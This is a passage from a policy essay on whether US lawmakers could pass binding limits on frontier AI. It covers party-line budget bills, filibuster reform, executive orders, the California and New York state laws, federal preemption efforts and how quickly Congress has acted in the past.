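Members of a party with a trifecta can still fail to agree on a bill. Republicans passed two reconciliation bills in 2025 and 2026, and after losing the midterms Senate Republicans wanted a third, worth $350 billion and mostly for defence. Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, reports that House Republicans thought it had no chance in the House unless it also cut spending. Jodey Arrington, the outgoing chairman of the House Budget Committee, said Senate Republicans feared that seeking savings in health care would invite amendments undoing the Medicaid cuts they had passed in 2025. On 18 November House leaders had to cancel a procedural vote because 14 Republicans were absent. Senate leaders had not formally given up on the package, but the House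 had only 16 days left in session.

It is a slightly unfair test of a trifecta, because the majority had just lost an election and some of its members had no further career in Congress to worry about. But Republicans mostly agree on defence, and military spending raises few problems under the Byrd rule. They still got stuck on how to pay for it. An AI tax would raise money and so avoid that argument, but it would probably be part of a package with other measures that had to be paid for.

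### Whether a majority for binding limits exists

The best available count of where members of Congress stand on AI comes from the news organisation NOTUS. Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor there, built a database of members' public statements and the AI bills they had sponsored, and sorted members into generally critical of AI, generally positive and mixed. She found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members. She then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right, and changed some labels after ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements.

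Nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical, and nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive. Fewer than 15 per cent of each party took the other side's usual position. This is a clear partisan split, although 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on a House task force jointly endorsed 85 recommendations on the same subject as recently as 2024.

A split between the parties does not give either one a majority for limits. If the 260 House Democrats elected in November divided as Mathur's sample did, about 156 would be critical of AI, short of the 218 needed for a majority. Adding every Democrat with mixed views would bring the total to just over 220. In the Senate, the same proportions would give about 34 critical Democrats, or 48 including those with mixed views, and they need 51. This calculation is very rough because the sample covers only members who had said or done something about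 AI, combines the two chambers, and predates an election that gave Democrats at least 45 more House seats.

The label "critical" also covers much more than support for binding limits. A member could receive it for sponsoring a bill to preserve state AI laws or for worrying about privacy. Mathur's results therefore suggest an upper limit on how many of the classified Democrats would have voted for a licensing law or a ban at the time, and the real number was probably much lower.

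Her correspondence with members' offices supports this. She had first classified a dozen more Democrats as critical, but after she emailed them, their staff said the label was too simple. Representative Dave Min of California had warned at a public event that the country could face "a revolution" over AI. He then sent a statement that also praised the "tremendous innovation" AI was bringing, and Mathur moved him to the mixed group. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told her that the AI industry's election spending affects members of Congress, which may explain some of the Democrats' caution. Other Democrats had concerns about China or did not want to look hostile to technology in general.

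Democrats who want legislation disagree about what it should do. Casar and Sanders want to ban superintelligence, while Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, have written a bill that would mainly set national safety rules and restrict what states may add. Republicans are divided too. Hawley wants mandatory testing with heavy fines, but Representative Tom McClintock of California told Mathur, "The less government is involved in this, the better." Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties.

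McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development than before, though not necessarily soon. Most Democratic lawmakers probably now support some new rules on AI. But nobody has shown that a majority of either chamber would vote to stop, cap or license frontier development, and Democrats have not united on these limits the way they had on climate by 2021.

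### Ending the filibuster, or making an exception

If such a majority existed, it could avoid the Byrd rule by abolishing the filibuster for ordinary bills. Then 51 senators could pass a licensing law with actual prohibitions, instead of a tax designed to imitate one. Democrats would need 51 votes of their own, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie in the Republicans' favour, so they could lose five of their 56. Independent Voter News counts at least four who publicly oppose outright abolition: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King.

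*Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (Stella, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer avoided a question about ending the filibuster on 1 December, the day Democrats elected him majority leader. In *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026), Columbia political scientist Gregory Wawro says that a larger majority does not mean every Democrat will vote the same way.

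Milder changes seem to have more support. The Senate could require opponents to keep talking on the floor, which would make a filibuster exhausting but still possible. It could also exempt particular subjects. Democrats tried to change the rules for voting rights in January 2022 and lost by 48 votes to 52, because Manchin and Sinema sided with the Republicans. Both have since left the Senate. But voting rights was about as central to the party as any issue, and an exception for AI would have to compete with exceptions for voting rights and abortion, both of which President Biden supported.

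Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, thinks the right moment for reform is when Democrats hold the Senate under a Republican president. There is a reasonable case for this, since neither party could use the change to pass its own programme for two years, so it would look less like a power grab, and the new rule would be ready if Democrats won the presidency in 2028. But senators would be taking a controversial vote with almost nothing to show for it before the next election.

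Abolishing the filibuster could also hurt supporters of AI limits. The filibuster currently stops a Republican majority from overriding state AI regulation with an ordinary law. If it were abolished and Republicans then won a trifecta in 2028, they could do with 51 Senate votes what they failed to do through the budget in 2025. Whether abolition helps the cause depends on which party wins the next trifecta.

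### Cancelling rules and acting by executive order

The Congressional Review Act also lets a simple Senate majority bypass the filibuster, but only to cancel federal agency rules. Agencies send each new rule to Congress, which then has about 60 days in session to disapprove it. The Senate can debate the disapproval for at most ten hours, and the president can veto it. If the disapproval takes effect, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

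The Congressional Review Act doesn't let Congress write a rule. At best, a majority could use it to cancel an agency's decision to abandon a strict rule, which would restore that rule, but this helps only if a strict rule already exists. The Congressional Review Act is more of a danger to AI limits than a means of creating them. If an agency finished rules for frontier models in the last months of an administration, an incoming majority from the other party could cancel them and prevent the agency from trying again.

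A president can act much faster than Congress, because an executive order needs no vote, but a later president can revoke it without one too. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used a 1950 law on defence production to make developers report training runs above 10^26 computing operations and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

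The main attraction of executive action is speed. But it is fragile, and a president also needs an existing law to act under. Congress has passed none that plainly authorises the licensing of AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, decided a little over five weeks before the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old and vague provision to push the electricity industry away from coal. If a president forbade a company to train a model, the company would very likely rely on that case to challenge the order.

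Trump has taken some executive steps. Mathur mentions a 2026 order that added some oversight of AI companies, and on 29 September Trump announced an accord with some of their leaders. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord will include internal and external reviews of the technology. The reviews may well catch problems, but a self-policing arrangement is not a binding limit, because the government cannot penalise a company simply for ignoring it.

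### States under one-party control

In many states, one party holds the governorship and the legislature, and a governor and a bare legislative majority can usually pass whatever they agree on. The two main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both come from states where Democrats have this control. These laws are the closest the United States has to binding statutory limits on frontier developers, though they mostly require disclosure.

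SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Developers must also tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

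The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with duties modelled on California's. The final version drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

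California's Senate gave SB 53 its final approval in close to a party-line vote, while New York's RAISE Act, which had the stronger limit, passed with bipartisan support. The California vote was 29 to 8, in a chamber with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 and its Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 and 103 seats in those chambers, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted yes.

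That counts somewhat against the view that only a committed party will legislate against the industry. The opposite view also has a problem, since the prohibition did not survive despite a vote of 58 to 1. In both states the outcome depended on a Democratic governor. Newsom had vetoed a tougher California bill in 2024, and Hochul rewrote New York's. One-party control removed the other party as an obstacle, but it left a governor with concerns about a large industry that could move elsewhere.

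States can move quickly, though. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after that veto, and the New York bill took about nine months from introduction to signature. A state can also regulate developers based elsewhere if they want to sell to its residents, but it would have far more trouble stopping a company from training a model in another state and using it only internally.

### Federal attempts to override the states

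After the Senate removed the AI provision from the 2025 budget bill, the administration turned to measures that needed no vote in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and attached the condition to leftover broadband money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

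None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, and it is right that an executive order alone cannot do so. Pressure can still lead states to weaken their laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a much weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. Legislators had other reasons to reconsider the law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

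Congress could override the states by statute, and the bill most likely to do it is Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover roughly the same subjects.

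On 19 November Trahan proposed reversing the bill's approach, so that it would set a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Democrats will control the House from January and are more likely to pass that version, but Trump is less likely to sign it. In late November Republicans were still trying to secure light federal rules before the new Congress met, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Ведомости. As of early December they had not succeeded, and the California and New York laws remained in place.

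### Thirteen years, and how long AI may allow

The House passed Waxman–Markey in June 2009, and Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act thirteen years later. Damage from climate change builds gradually, so a late law still prevents some of it. But a limit on frontier AI might achieve very little if it passed after the systems it was meant to prevent had been built.

Supporters might not have to wait as long again. If a party that wanted limits won a trifecta in the 2028 elections, it could start in January 2029. The American Rescue Plan became law seven weeks after Biden's inauguration, and the Inflation Reduction Act almost 19 months after it. Those timelines suggest that a party-line law, most likely a tax, could pass between March 2029 and the middle of 2030.

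Several prominent forecasts put the critical period earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. The update gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that another group, Sentinel, had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

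These forecasts rest heavily on judgement, and both groups had recently revised theirs, so the dates are uncertain. But a law passed in 2029 would come before such systems only if the forecasts are too early by two years or more. Planning around the next trifecta is reasonable for someone who expects them in the late 2030s, but not for someone who believes the AI Futures Project.

It took thirteen years without a shock, but public alarm or a serious AI incident could make Congress act much sooner. Congress has sometimes moved very fast. The times below depend on the starting points chosen, but they give an idea of the range.

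| Law | Counting from | Wait | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, 2001 | September 11 attacks | 45 days | 98–1 |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 22 months | 60–39 |
| Gun safety law, 2022 | Sandy Hook school shooting | 9½ years | 65–33 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | House vote for Waxman–Markey | 13 years | 51–50 |
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Failure of President Clinton's plan | 15½ years | 60–39 |

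The quickest law followed the September 11 attacks and had nearly unanimous support. Both parties wanted to respond and broadly agreed on how, so for a few weeks the filibuster hardly mattered. A comparable AI disaster might produce 67 senators for strict limits, or persuade Trump to sign them. Limits could then become law before 2029, but through a pause in the partisan conflict rather than a victory by one side.

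The discouraging case is Sandy Hook, where a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a primary school in December 2012. Polls found overwhelming support for wider background checks on gun buyers, but four months later a background-check amendment got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The parties had settled their positions on guns long before, and the shooting did not change enough senators' minds. If AI becomes as partisan as guns before the first serious incident, the incident may change much less than people expect.
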